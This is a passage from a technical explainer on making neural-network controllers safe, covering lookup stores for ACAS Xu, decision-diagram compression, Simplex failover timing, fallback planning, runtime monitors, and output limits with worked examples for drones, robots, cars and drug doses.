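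Christensen and colleagues compare these totals with a 4 GiB table, about 860 times the size of the HCAS version. But that table belongs to the full ACAS X system, not the two simplified ones. The HCAS and VCAS networks output only the winning advisory, without scores, and a plain list could store that in one byte per grid point. The list would take about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS, less than the finished hybrid in each case. The study therefore shows that the method works, but not that it saves memory.

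It is also unclear whether the savings would appear at full size. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a full ACAS Xu grid would have about 1.2 billion points per network. With the same 40 networks and the same 0.35 percent error rate, the store would need 168 million entries. At 21 bytes each, enough for five inputs and an advisory, the entries would take up about 3.5 GB, more than the table Julian and colleagues set out to compress.

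### What happens between the points

Real aircraft are almost never exactly on a grid point. The grid version rounds each measurement to the nearest point before it consults the store or runs the network, so the system is guaranteed to give the table's answer for that point. The check does not show that this answer is right for the aircraft's actual position.

The rounding can be coarse. HCAS has a grid point every 9 degrees of bearing, so rounding can shift the intruder by up to 4.5 degrees. At a distance of 13,000 feet, the maximum shift moves it sideways by about 1,000 feet, twice the distance that defines a near collision. Beyond 40,000 feet, the grid points are 8,000 feet apart, so rounding can change the distance by up to 4,000 feet.

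It is unclear whether this rounding changes the original design, because the sources disagree about how the table works between points. Christensen and colleagues say the original systems interpolate, blending the scores of the surrounding points. Julian and colleagues and Boniol and colleagues describe the ACAS Xu table as using the nearest point. Rounding reproduces the original's behaviour exactly if the original uses the nearest point, but if it interpolates, the grid version can give different answers near the borders between advisories.

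Skipping the rounding would be worse, because a network can match the table at two neighbouring points and still return something else between them, which a check of the points alone would miss. For this reason, Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, proposed rounding inputs before they reach the network. The network then receives only a finite set of inputs, and engineers can test them all.

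Matching the table is also different from avoiding collisions, because a collision depends on a whole series of advisories and on how the aircraft moves. Bak and Tran checked such series for networks with rounded inputs and proved that, under their ideal conditions, the system avoids near collisions if its own aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof does not cover the same networks without rounding, for which they found a near collision at 964 feet per second, just below that speed range.

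### When engineers can use stored answers

The method needs a reference that people trust more than the model. For ACAS Xu, that reference is its table, which is the standard the system has to meet. The diabetes model has no such reference because nobody can list the correct prediction for every possible patient.

Even a trusted reference may contain mistakes, and the store will reproduce them. Boniol and colleagues tested the five tables against ten safety properties that Katz and colleagues had written for the networks, and four properties failed in at least one table. One of these requires a strong right turn when an intruder is close and approaching from the left. The failures may not all be faults in the tables, because Katz and colleagues wrote some properties for a single network and its particular situation. Still, somebody has to decide whether the property or the table is right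 before the table can serve as the reference.

Treating the table as correct also removes any improvements in the network over the table. Julian and colleagues describe a simulated encounter in which their network alerted seven seconds before the table did and so avoided a near collision. Storing the table's answer wherever the two disagree would replace such an early alert with the table's later one.

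The model must also have few inputs. With 41 values for each input, three inputs give about 69,000 combinations and five give about 116 million. Even a black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels has about 10²³⁶ possible versions, so no one can check a camera model this way.

The inputs also need known limits, and the software has to reject any value outside them, because neither the store nor the check covers those values. Within the limits, the store doesn't protect against a faulty sensor. If a sensor measures an intruder's distance as 8 km when it is actually 2 km, the system will give the correct answer for 8 km.

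No full table of correct answers exists for the drone, but engineers know one safe answer for a whole region before launch. They can store it as a single rule that returns "unsafe" whenever the temperature is below 0 °C. The rule applies only on the launch pad, because returning a fixed "unsafe" can be dangerous in flight.

### Compressing the table exactly

If engineers trust the table, they may not need a network. Boniol and colleagues compressed the ACAS Xu tables with binary decision diagrams, which store a table as a chain of yes-or-no tests and merge repeated parts.

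Suppose a table has eight distances, numbered 0 to 7 and written in binary as 000 to 111. The answer is "turn" for 0 to 3 and "clear" for 4 to 7. The first digit is 0 for every "turn" and 1 for every "clear", so the diagram needs only one test in place of eight entries. If the answer is "turn" only for 0 to 2, the diagram needs three tests, because it has to separate 2 from 3. Large uniform regions therefore take up little space, and most of the diagram describes the borders between advisories.

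The size of the diagram depends on the order of the tests. For one of the five tables, reordering them cut the diagram from 902,180 tests to 483,638. The team also numbered the grid so that neighbouring values differ in only one binary digit, which makes neighbouring regions more likely to share parts of the diagram.

| Version | Size for each of the five tables |
|---|---|
| Original table with all scores | 944 MB |
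| Original table with only the winning advisory | about 94 MB |
| Networks alone, with errors | 0.5 MB |
| Networks with a store | at least 65 MB |
| Binary decision diagram | 1.8 to 2.8 MB |

The five diagrams together take about 12 MB, well below Julian and colleagues' target of 120 MB. They match the tables at every grid point, with both speeds free to vary. They also run faster than the networks, averaging 7 microseconds per answer on one small embedded computer, compared with 514 for a network.

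The comparison with the hybrid is less certain. Boniol and colleagues took the 65 MB figure from an earlier thesis that fixed one of the inputs. Christensen and colleagues give 122 to 218 MB for the networks in Damour and colleagues' version, although a single network of the usual size takes only about 53 kB. The hybrid's real size is unknown because nobody has published one for the full set of inputs. For now, the diagrams are the stronger choice for this table because they are exact, small and complete.

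They have limits too. Like the grid version, they answer only for grid points, so the system still has to round its measurements. A table whose answers changed irregularly from point to point would compress poorly. The diagrams also keep only the winning advisory and discard the scores, which ACAS Xu uses when it faces several intruders or is unsure where one of them is. In the case of an uncertain position, the system considers several possible situations sᵢ, each with a weight bᵢ, and chooses

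a* = argmaxₐ Σᵢ bᵢ Q(sᵢ, a)

Suppose the intruder is in a harmless position with weight 0.6 and on a collision course with weight 0.4. In the harmless position, "clear" scores 10 and "turn" scores 8. On the collision course, "clear" scores −100 and "turn" scores 5. The weighted total is −34 for "clear" and 6.8 for "turn", so the system turns. If it had only the highest-scoring advisory for each position, a weighted vote would pick "clear" by 0.6 to 0.4.

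Boniol and colleagues estimate that adding the scores would take about 15 more bits and make the diagrams much larger. The published hybrids don't solve this problem either. Christensen and colleagues trained their networks to output only the winning advisory. Damour and colleagues' networks estimate scores, but the box check covers only the final advisory for one intruder, so it doesn't guarantee a decision that combines scores from several intruders.

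## Handing over to a backup function

Stored answers help only with errors that engineers have listed in advance. If a camera lens gets dirty during a journey, the system has to detect the problem and switch to a backup function early enough for the backup to work.

### The Simplex architecture

Many failover designs follow the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" (2001). Crenshaw (2008) explains it as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. A high-performance controller, which may be a neural network, does the job as well as it can and does not have to be proven safe. A simpler, high-assurance controller serves as the backup, and engineers verify that it keeps the system safe. A decision module chooses between them in every control cycle.

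*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) applies the design to a delivery robot on a pavement about 2 metres wide. The robot must stay within 1 metre of its planned path. Its high-performance controller learned to steer by trial and error, and its backup is a geometric rule that steers towards a point further along the path. In each cycle, the decision module predicts where the learned controller's command would put the robot one step later. If the backup could still bring the robot back from there without breaking the 1-metre limit, the command goes to the wheels. Otherwise the backup takes over while it can still bring the robot back within that limit.

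The decision module therefore only has to check whether the backup could correct a command's effects, not whether the command is good. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) point out in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that engineers can then change the high-performance controller without repeating the safety verification.

According to *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017), the guarantee holds only if the backup and the decision module run correctly in every control cycle, so an operating-system crash that stops either one removes the protection. Both also need the robot's true position. If that position comes from a camera model that has just failed, the decision module may treat the robot as being in the middle of the pavement when it is about to go off the edge.

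### The recovery set and the latest time to switch

The recovery set contains all the states from which the backup can bring the system to safety and keep it there. It is smaller than the set of states in which nothing has gone wrong yet. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car heading towards a wall at 100 miles an hour from two feet away, which has not hit anything yet but can no longer brake in time.

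A car that approaches an obstacle at speed *v* and can brake at a constant rate *a* stops in time *T* = *v*/*a*. Its average speed while braking is *v*/2, so it needs a distance of *vT*/2 to stop. The recovery set consists of all combinations of speed and distance to the obstacle in which the distance is at least *vT*/2.

The monitor also needs some time to detect the trouble, *t*_d, and the system needs some time to switch, *t*_s. If the obstacle is a distance *D* away at time zero, the car would reach it at time *D*/*v*. The latest time at which the system can decide to switch is

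t_switch = D/v − T/2 − t_s

and the first sign of trouble has to appear at least *t*_d before that.

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a stationary lorry 100 metres away. The car can brake at 5 metres per second squared, detection takes 0.5 seconds and switching to the backup takes 0.2 seconds.

| Event | Latest time | Distance left |
|---|---|---|
| First sign of trouble | 2.3 s | 54 m |
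| Monitor orders the switch | 2.8 s | 44 m |
| Brakes take effect | 3.0 s | 40 m |
| Car stops | 7.0 s | 0 m |

If the first sign appears 0.2 seconds later, at 2.5 seconds, the car still hits the lorry at about 23 km/h. On a wet road that halves the braking rate, the first sign must appear by 0.3 seconds. On ice, with a braking rate of 1 metre per second squared, the car needs 200 metres to stop and was outside the recovery set from the start. The decision module therefore needs data on the road's grip or must be designed for the worst case.

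The calculation also assumes that the car holds its speed until the brakes act. A faulty model might instead accelerate the car, and at 2 metres per second squared this would raise the distance needed from 54 to about 60 metres. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common way to allow for this by shrinking the recovery set by a margin based on the fastest possible change of state and the length of a time step.

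Switching to the backup much earlier than necessary reduces service, and people may refuse to accept it. Auto GCAS, a system that stops F-16 fighters from flying into the ground, rolls the aircraft level and pulls up when a crash is imminent. In 1995, researchers tested when pilots would welcome this by having them dive towards the ground and start a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. Hobbs and colleagues report that the designers concluded pilots would not regard an automatic recovery as a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. All the delays and uncertainties therefore have to fit within those 1.5 seconds.

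For most systems, no short formula gives the recovery set. Engineers can calculate it in advance, which leaves only a quick check at run time, but the calculation becomes too hard for complicated systems and usually leaves out many safe states. Alternatively, the running system can simulate the backup from the current state and check that it ends somewhere safe. Hobbs and colleagues note that simulation copes better with changing surroundings but becomes less reliable the further ahead it predicts.

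Both approaches rely on a description of how the vehicle moves, and an error in that description can matter more than the choice between them. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, tested a later version of their delivery robot with faults injected into its controller. They varied how far ahead the decision module predicted the robot's position, in steps of 0.05 seconds. The table gives the robot's largest distance from the path in metres, and any distance above 1 metre is a failure.

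| Look-ahead | Idealised simulation | Detailed simulation, circular path | Real robot, circular paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 0.98 | 3.28 | 11.44 |
| 5 steps | not tested | 1.22 | 2.31 |
| 10 steps | not tested | 0.81 | 1.11 |
| 15 steps | not tested | 0.47 | 0.68 |

A look-ahead of one step was enough in the idealised simulation because the simulated robot moved exactly as the calculation assumed. The detailed simulation added wheel slip and sensor noise, which the calculation had left out. On the real robot, only a look-ahead of 15 steps, or 0.75 seconds, prevented every failure. With no failures in 70 interventions at that setting, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 4 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The mathematical proof applies only to the idealised robot. The team found the look-ahead for the real robot by trial, so the evidence that it works there has to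 come from the tests.

### Planning so that a fallback always exists

A decision module can switch to a backup only if a safe fallback exists at that moment. Engineers can make the system choose its normal actions so that one always does. They had already used this approach for automated cars and for spacecraft that might lose some of their thrust. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, extended it to vehicles whose camera model might fail.

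Their method builds on model predictive control (MPC), in which a controller plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again. At every step, Sinha and colleagues calculate two plans. The normal plan uses the camera model's estimates and pursues the goal. The fallback plan uses only measurements that remain reliable without the camera model, such as the drone's own speed and tilt. It has to end in a state where the vehicle can stay safe indefinitely without the camera, such as parked on open ground. (The paper reserves the term "recovery set" for these end states.)

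Both plans must begin with the same action so that the vehicle can take it and still follow the rest of the fallback plan if the alarm sounds one step later. The vehicle uses the fallback plan made before the alarm because a new one would start from a position estimate that may be wrong. The controller does not take any action that lacks a fallback plan.

Sinha and colleagues proved that the vehicle stays within its safety limits if a fallback exists at the start and the monitor reports the first serious perception error on time. The proof assumes that the remaining sensors stay accurate and that disturbances such as wind stay within known bounds. To limit missed detections, the team recorded the monitor's anomaly score at the first serious error in each of a set of calibration runs. They then set the alarm threshold so that all but a chosen share δ of these errors would trigger it. With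 *n* recorded errors, the chance of missing a new one is at most

δ + 1/(n + 1)

provided that the new conditions resemble the calibration runs. With 49 recorded errors and δ = 0.08, the limit is 10 percent. The second term means that a limit of one in a million would need about a million recorded errors, so this calibration alone cannot reach the levels that aviation requires.

The drone experiments were simulations in which the monitor detected failures perfectly. In one, a drone was landing by camera when its position estimate became random. The fallback plan broke off the landing and climbed away, while an ordinary controller that planned only for a working camera crashed. In the other, the drone had to cross a road where it must not land. It slowed down and kept a landing spot on the near side within reach until it found a plan that could reach the far side. A controller that didn't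 look for a fallback until the failure occurred had to land on the road. These experiments illustrate why the fallback has to shape normal flight, but they don't measure how often a real drone with an imperfect monitor would be safe.

The 2023 method never returns control after an alarm, and it plans for only one fallback policy at a time. The 2026 study by Jäger and colleagues, which builds on Simplex rather than on Sinha and colleagues' work, addresses both limitations. It gives the robot two versions of the steering rule as backups. The slower one can recover from more positions, and the faster one returns to the path sooner. A command passes if either backup could correct its effects, and the robot may switch backups during a recovery. The set of positions a backup can recover from, its recovery set, also depends on the bends ahead, because a robot can recover from some positions on a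 gentle curve but not on a tight one. Calculating each backup's recovery sets in advance took about 100 minutes, but checking a command on the robot never took more than 4.2 milliseconds.

Adding the second backup let the main controller keep control slightly longer in the idealised simulation, where the robot was on average 0.44 metres from its path when the decision module intervened, compared with 0.41 metres with the slower backup alone. On the real robot with a 10-step look-ahead, however, the robot exceeded the 1-metre limit in 3 of 43 interventions with the pair of backups, and in none of the 86 with a single backup. Jäger and colleagues traced the failures to direct switches to the faster backup during a recovery.

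### An aircraft that taxis by camera

NASA researchers have studied failover for an unmanned aircraft that taxis along the centreline of a runway (He and Schumann, 2024, *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*). A neural network uses images from a camera on the right wing to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centreline and how many degrees its nose points away from that line. A simple controller uses these two estimates to steer. All tests took place in a flight simulator.

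The monitor consists of conventional software that checks a list of written conditions, using data that arrive once a second.

| What the monitor checks | Examples of conditions |
|---|---|
| Starting situation | The aircraft is on the correct runway, standing still, at a position from which earlier runs succeeded |
| Network output | The estimates stay within limits, do not freeze and do not jump |
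| Aircraft movement | The aircraft does not weave, and does not keep heading outwards when it is already near the edge |
| Surroundings | The time is between 9:00 and 14:30, and the image is not too blurred |
| Camera | It works, the brightness is normal, and no dirt covers a critical part of the image |
| The switch itself | The system does not keep switching between the same two functions |

If the active network breaks a condition, the monitor first looks for another network that suits the situation. If none does, the system switches to a fallback that engineers have verified by conventional means.

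The researchers found the conditions by running the system many times under different circumstances. The network had trained only on images from 9:00. Its success rate was satisfactory in the morning, rose towards noon and fell after 14:00. By mid-afternoon the aircraft's shadow lay across the runway, and tracking effectively stopped working. The permitted period runs until 14:30, so it seems to include half an hour of declining performance.

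A second network can be useful when there is dirt on the lens. The first network performed better overall but failed when dirt covered certain parts of the image. The second was less sensitive to dirt, so the system switches to it when a spot appears in one of those parts.

He and Schumann measured the networks but not the complete system with its switch, and they don't specify the verified fallback. Sinha and colleagues tested a complete system on a similar task in the same simulator, with braking to a stop as the fallback. They trained their network on 40,000 images from clear mornings, then added rain, snow and darkness in the test runs. They used 100 runs for calibration and 900 for testing. When they allowed a 10 percent chance of missing an error, no aircraft left the runway. More than 80 percent of the stops prevented the aircraft from leaving the runway or breaking another limit.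 The rest were unnecessary, because the monitor reacts to errors in the position estimate, including some that would have done no harm.

### Choosing the backup

The backup has to fit the failure, the time available and the place where it happens.

| Backup | When it suits | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional algorithm | The job has a simpler version, such as steering towards a point on a known path | It may need information that only the failed model supplied |
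| Second model | Engineers know where each model is weak, and the weak places differ | The same input may mislead both models |
| Last safe command | The gap is very short | The surroundings change while the command stays the same |
| Stop | Standing still is safe, and there is room to stop | The stopped system blocks others or no longer provides a vital service |
| Human | There is plenty of time, and the person understands the situation | The person may be slow, distracted or unable to act |

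A conventional algorithm is usually the easiest backup to verify, and it need not match the model's performance. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* describes a "limp home" backup as one option and notes that its suitability depends on how often the system will need it. For example, a backup that halves a vehicle's speed is a minor nuisance if it runs once a year but a serious loss of service if it runs every day.

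Repeating the last safe command works for only a short time. Suppose a car travelling at 20 metres a second keeps the steering angle from a bend with a radius of 200 metres after the road straightens. It will be about 1 metre off course after one second and 4 metres after two. The fallback plans of Sinha and colleagues avoid this problem because each is a sequence of actions that ends in a safe state.

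Stopping is attractive because a parked vehicle needs no further decisions, but it isn't always safe or possible. A car that stops on a level crossing is in more danger than one that keeps moving, a ventilator that stops endangers the patient, and a fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in the air. Hobbs and colleagues suggest that such an aircraft can fly in a safe circle instead, and that a spacecraft can move to a safe orbit. Fuel still limits how long this can last, so somebody has to plan what follows.

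Handing control to a person takes longer because the person needs time to understand what is happening. If the car's driver in the lorry example needs 5 seconds to take over, rather than the automatic switch's 0.2 seconds, the first sign of trouble has to appear when the lorry is still 150 metres away. If it appeared at 54 metres, the car would hit the lorry before the driver had touched the brake.

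The person may also be unable to respond. In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 lost consciousness in a tight turn, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Warnings sounded in the cockpit, and the instructor shouted over the radio three times for the student to recover. Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Here the software was the backup for a human pilot, and a design that relied on the pilot to take over from the software would have failed.

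Any backup needs conditions for when it may be used. Auto GCAS does not act during landing or refuelling, or when a system it depends on has failed. Hobbs and colleagues explain that, with faulty navigation data, it might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground.

### Switching back

Once the danger has passed, the system may return control to the model. If it does so as soon as the alarm clears, it can switch back and forth. Suppose the drone's monitor hands over to the backup when the air temperature drops below 1 °C. Successive readings of 1.1, 0.9, 1.1 and 0.9 °C would cause three switches.

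Hysteresis prevents this by using different limits for leaving and returning. The drone could switch to the backup below 1 °C and return only above 3 °C, so small changes in the readings would not make it switch back and forth. Designers can also require a minimum time under the backup, called the dwell time, so that the vehicle can settle before switching back. Jäger and colleagues used a dwell time in 2025 and replaced it in 2026 with a check that the robot was close enough to its path. The three strengths of hysteresis they tried made no systematic difference, probably because the limit for returning was already well inside the limit for leaving.

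A switching rule can also require a condition to persist for a set time. In the 2023 version of the taxiing paper, He and Schumann allow a switch to the second network only if the image has been blurred for 10 seconds and that network has been inactive for the previous 20. This prevents rapid switching, but the 10 seconds count towards the detection delay. An aircraft taxiing at 5 metres a second and pointing 3 degrees away from the centreline drifts about 2.6 metres sideways in that time. It is therefore safer to switch to a verified backup quickly and delay only the return.

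Neither hysteresis nor a delay removes the original problem. When the backup orders a descent, the drone moves into warmer air. At 3 °C, about 300 metres lower, the model takes over again, classifies the path as safe and sends the drone back up into the cold. Hysteresis slows this cycle but does not end it. Returning to the model should therefore also require evidence that the cause has gone, such as a new path that stays below the freezing level. The system should also limit the number of returns and, once it reaches the limit, stay with the backup until a person has examined the problem.

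Switching can also make the steering command jump. If the model is steering 10 degrees to the right and the backup commands 5 degrees to the left, the command changes by 15 degrees at once. This can throw passengers sideways, wear out the steering or make the vehicle skid. The system can limit how fast the steering changes, but at 30 degrees a second the change takes half a second, which should be counted in the switching delay. A car at 20 metres a second travels 10 metres in that time.

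Blending the two commands gives a smoother change:

u = (1 − σ) · u_model + σ · u_backup

Here *u* is the command that goes to the vehicle, and σ rises from 0 to 1 during the handover. However, a mixture of two safe commands may be unsafe. If the model steers left around a tree and the backup steers right, an equal mixture sends the vehicle straight into the tree. Jäger and colleagues (2026) note that such conflicts make blended control hard to verify. Running the backup continuously keeps its internal values up to date, which reduces the jump at takeover without mixing the commands.

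### Failover for a hazard with a known region

A general failover has to recognise any kind of model error and needs a backup that can do the whole job. Both requirements are easier to meet if the dangerous errors cluster in a known region.

The switch can then respond to a sign that the system has entered the region. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* describes a monitor with its own sensor for conditions known to weaken the model, such as a light sensor beside a camera model trained in good visibility. For the drone, the sensor is a thermometer. Suppose 950 of 1,000 planned flights stay in mild air. A general monitor with a 3 percent false-alarm rate would interrupt nearly 30 of those 950 flights, whereas a temperature rule would interrupt almost none.

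A measured boundary also gives early warning. When the drone climbs, switching at 1 °C starts the handover roughly half a minute before the air reaches freezing. The system doesn't have to wait for the model to make a mistake, so the detection delay no longer uses up the time the backup needs.

The backup only has to be good inside the region where it takes over. Suppose a cautious weather rule allows flights only in dry air and wrongly cancels 30 percent of all safe flights. It would be a poor backup for all flights, but if it is used only for the 50 flights in freezing air, it cancels at most 15 of them unnecessarily, and its mistakes in mild weather have no effect. Engineers can also concentrate their testing on freezing conditions.

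These advantages depend on knowing the boundary accurately. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* warns that engineers often find the boundary while they develop the model, with less rigour than the monitor's integrity level demands. A verified switch at 0 °C does not protect the drone if the model starts to fail at 2 °C in damp air. Engineers therefore have to verify the boundary as strictly as the switch, and test the handover on both sides of it. The general failover may still be needed for undiscovered errors outside the region.

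## Checking, limiting and withholding outputs

Output range monitoring compares each of the model's answers with limits before the rest of the system acts on it. To set a limit, engineers only need to know which answers cannot be right, whereas for a stored answer they need to know the right answer in advance.

### Four kinds of limit

Suppose a model recommends doses of a drug, and software checks each dose before a nurse sees it. (All figures are invented.) No adult should receive more than 1,000 mg at once, so engineers set that as a fixed limit. The model then recommends 600 mg for a child who weighs 20 kg. The dose passes the check because 600 mg is normal for an adult. A limit of 15 mg per kilogram of body weight would block the dose, since the maximum for this child would be 15 × 20 = 300 mg.

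Each check in the table stops a dose that the check above it lets through.

| Check | Rule | Dose it stops | Dose it lets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit | At most 1,000 mg | 6,000 mg | 600 mg for the 20 kg child |
| Limit computed from the patient | At most 15 mg per kg, here 300 mg | 600 mg | 280 mg, when the last dose was 120 mg |
| Limit on the rate of change | At most 25 percent above the last dose, here 150 mg | 280 mg | A third dose of 300 mg after two others |
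| Simple physical model | At most 500 mg in the body at once | The third dose of 300 mg | 250 mg for a child who is allergic to the drug |

The weight-based limit works only if the weight is correct. If someone enters the child's weight in pounds, the software treats the number as 44 kg, calculates a limit of 660 mg and accepts the dose of 600 mg.

A limit on the rate of change stops sudden jumps but not a slow climb. Four increases of 25 percent, each within the limit, take the dose from 120 mg to 293 mg. The limit can also block a large increase that the patient urgently needs.

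The physical model in the last row assumes that the body removes half of the drug every four hours. If the child receives a dose *D* every four hours, the amount in the body just after dose *n* is

Aₙ = D + Aₙ₋₁ / 2

With doses of 300 mg, the amounts are 300, 450 and 525 mg. The third dose takes the amount above the 500 mg limit, although the dose passes every check on single doses.

Vehicles need computed limits too. The stopping distance used to time a failover also gives the highest safe speed for a car with braking rate *a* at a distance *d* from an obstacle:

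v_max = √(2ad)

If the vehicle brakes at 5 metres per second squared, the speed limit is 20 metres per second when the obstacle is 40 metres away and 10 metres per second when it is 10 metres away. A fixed limit of 30 metres per second would allow a command to drive at 20 metres per second in both cases.

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) describes a general version of this check for controllers that learn by trial and error. Software calculates every state that a command could lead to, allowing for disturbances such as wind. It accepts the command only if all those states are safe and each one leaves another safe command available. The calculation is conservative, so it also rejects some safe commands. The guarantee depends on a correct description of the vehicle and on measurements with known error bounds, so the limit will be wrong if the distance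 to the obstacle comes from a faulty camera model.

### Setting a limit and the cost of widening it

An output limit should be the value at which the output can put the whole system in a dangerous state, minus a margin for measurement errors and delays. The highest value in the training data is a poor substitute. It may be a mistake, or it may be too low because rare patients who need high doses are missing from the data.

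The values of right and wrong answers usually overlap, so no limit separates them perfectly. Suppose the right doses for different patients are normally distributed with a mean of 10 mg per kilogram and a standard deviation of 2 mg per kilogram. The model sometimes doubles a dose by mistake, so the doubled doses have a mean of 20 mg per kilogram and a standard deviation of 4 mg per kilogram.

| Limit (mg per kg) | Right doses stopped, per 10,000 | Doubled doses let through |
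|---|---|---|
| 14 | 228 | 6.7% |
| 15 | 62 | 10.6% |
| 16 | 13 | 15.9% |
| 18 | 0.3 | 30.9% |

Widening the limit from 15 to 18 removes nearly all the false alarms but almost triples the share of doubled doses that get through. If the model doubles one dose in 10,000, the limit of 15 produces roughly 70 false alarms for each error it stops. That many false alarms may tempt the hospital to widen the limit.

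More information about the patient can reduce both kinds of mistake. Suppose the software also receives a measure of the patient's kidney function, and correct doses for patients with similar kidney function have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of only 1. A limit of 14 then stops 3 of every 100,000 correct doses and lets through about 0.1 percent of doubled doses. When a limit causes too many false alarms, engineers should look for another measurement before loosening the limit.

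### Plausible wrong answers

Range monitoring detects impossible answers but not plausible wrong ones. If a child needs 150 mg and the model recommends 180 mg, the wrong dose can pass all four checks. To set limits so narrow that only the right dose passed, the check would have to calculate that dose itself, which would make the model unnecessary.

A class label, such as the drone model's "safe", has no range to check, so it needs a rule that links it to the situation, such as "never accept 'safe' when the air is below 0 °C". Many classifiers also report a confidence between 0 and 1, but checking that the score is in that range doesn't show whether the label is right.

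### Clamp, reject, replace or choose again

Suppose the right dose for the 20 kg child is 150 mg and the limit is 300 mg, but a misplaced decimal point turns the model's answer into 1,500 mg. The software can respond in four ways.

| Response | What the child receives | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Clamp to the limit | 300 mg | Twice the right dose, and it looks ordinary |
| Reject the answer | Nothing until a clinician decides | Treatment comes late |
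| Use a safe default | A low standard dose, such as 100 mg | The dose may be too weak |
| Remove forbidden answers and take the best that remains | The model's highest-scoring dose of 300 mg or less | The model's second choice may be wrong too |

Clamping replaces an impossible output with the most extreme one the system permits. If the fault persists, the child receives 300 mg every four hours, and the amount in the body approaches 600 mg instead of the intended 300 mg. Each clamped dose passes the weight-based check, so only the physical model would stop the repeated doses.

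Clamping is reasonable when noise pushes an output slightly past the limit. If a steering limit is 10 degrees and the model commands 10.2, reducing the command to 10 changes little. A command of 90 degrees is evidence that the model has failed, so there is no more reason to trust the clamped value of 10 degrees than the original. Engineers can clamp small excesses, reject large ones and count both. Many small excesses in a row also suggest a fault.

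Clamping can also perform worse than other ways of handling unsafe commands. Krasowski and colleagues compared three methods on a simulated drone that had to hover in place. One moved an unsafe command to the nearest safe one, which is a general form of clamping. Another replaced it with a random safe command, and the third let the controller choose only from safe commands. All three prevented safety violations, while unprotected controllers kept causing them. Random replacement performed best on average across five learning algorithms, with ten runs each.

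Krasowski and colleagues found that commands at the edge of the safe set often left few safe commands for the next step. After several unsafe commands in a row, the controller had almost no choice left. Small rounding errors could also prevent the software from finding a nearest safe command, so clamping needed a fallback.

The random commands helped partly because the controllers were still learning and needed to try different actions, so these results don't mean that a car should choose its steering at random. The more useful result for a finished system is that a fixed fail-safe command was simple to build and was among the best methods when combined with a penalty during training for each unsafe proposal. The study tested only two simple tasks, this one and balancing a pendulum.

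Removing forbidden answers is easiest when the model chooses from a short list. If π(a) is the probability the model gives to answer *a*, and φ(a) is 1 for permitted answers and 0 for forbidden ones, the new probabilities are

π_new(a) = φ(a) π(a) / Σ_b φ(b) π(b)

Suppose a collision-avoidance model assigns a probability of 70 percent to "clear of conflict", 15 percent to a weak left turn and 15 percent to the other three turns combined. If a rule forbids "clear of conflict" and the software rescales the remaining probabilities to total 100 percent, the weak left turn rises from 15 to 50 percent without any new evidence for it. A later function that accepts any answer above 40 percent would then accept the turn only because of the rescaling. The software should therefore also pass on the original probability and a flag showing that it removed the model's first choice.

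### Networks that correct their own answers

Leino, Fromherz and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification*, built this kind of correction into a final layer that engineers can add to an existing network. They tested it on the 45 ACAS Xu networks, which choose between "clear of conflict" and four turns. Thirty-six of the networks violated at least one safety property that applied to them.

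The layer enforces rules about the order of the network's scores. One rule applies when the intruder is far away and much slower, and the previous advisory was a turn. In that situation, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score. The layer works in four steps:

1. Find the rules that apply to the current input.
2. If the scores already satisfy them, leave the scores alone.
3. Otherwise, look for an order that satisfies the rules, and keep the network's first choice if any permitted order allows it.
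4. Rearrange the existing scores to match that order.

Leino and colleagues give an example in which "clear of conflict" has the lowest score, and the layer corrects it.

| Advisory | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Clear of conflict | 100 | 300 |
| Weak left | 900 | 900 |
| Weak right | 300 | 140 |
| Strong left | 140 | 100 |
| Strong right | 500 | 500 |

The network still recommends a weak left turn, and the scores now satisfy the rule. If the rules contradict each other for some input, the layer returns no answer. This never happens with the ACAS Xu rules, so Leino and colleagues could prove that all 45 corrected networks satisfy them for every input. Their rules cover nine of the ten published properties. The tenth limits the size of a score rather than its rank.

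The corrected networks scored 100 percent on accuracy, compared with about 94 percent for networks retrained to satisfy the same properties. However, the test treated the original networks' outputs as the correct answers, so those networks also scored 100 percent by definition. None of the test points required the layer to change a network's first choice. The result therefore shows that the layer does not change ordinary advisories, but it does not show whether the layer's corrections are good advice. The correction took about 0.26 milliseconds on a powerful graphics processor, which is negligible for a system that issues one advisory a second.

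A permitted answer can still be wrong. For example, another rule forbids "clear of conflict" from having the highest score when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. It doesn't specify which way to turn, so the layer can satisfy it by outputting a poor turn.

The guarantee also applies to only one intruder position at a time. When ACAS Xu is unsure of the position, it adds up the scores for several possible ones. If two positions are equally likely and the rule forbids "clear" from coming first in either, "clear" can still come first in the total when a different advisory beats it in each position.

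| | Clear | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1 | 9 | 10 | 0 |
| Position 2 | 9 | 0 | 10 |
| Average | 9 | 5 | 5 |

Both positions satisfy the rule, yet "clear" wins on average. Engineers would have to check the combined scores as well.

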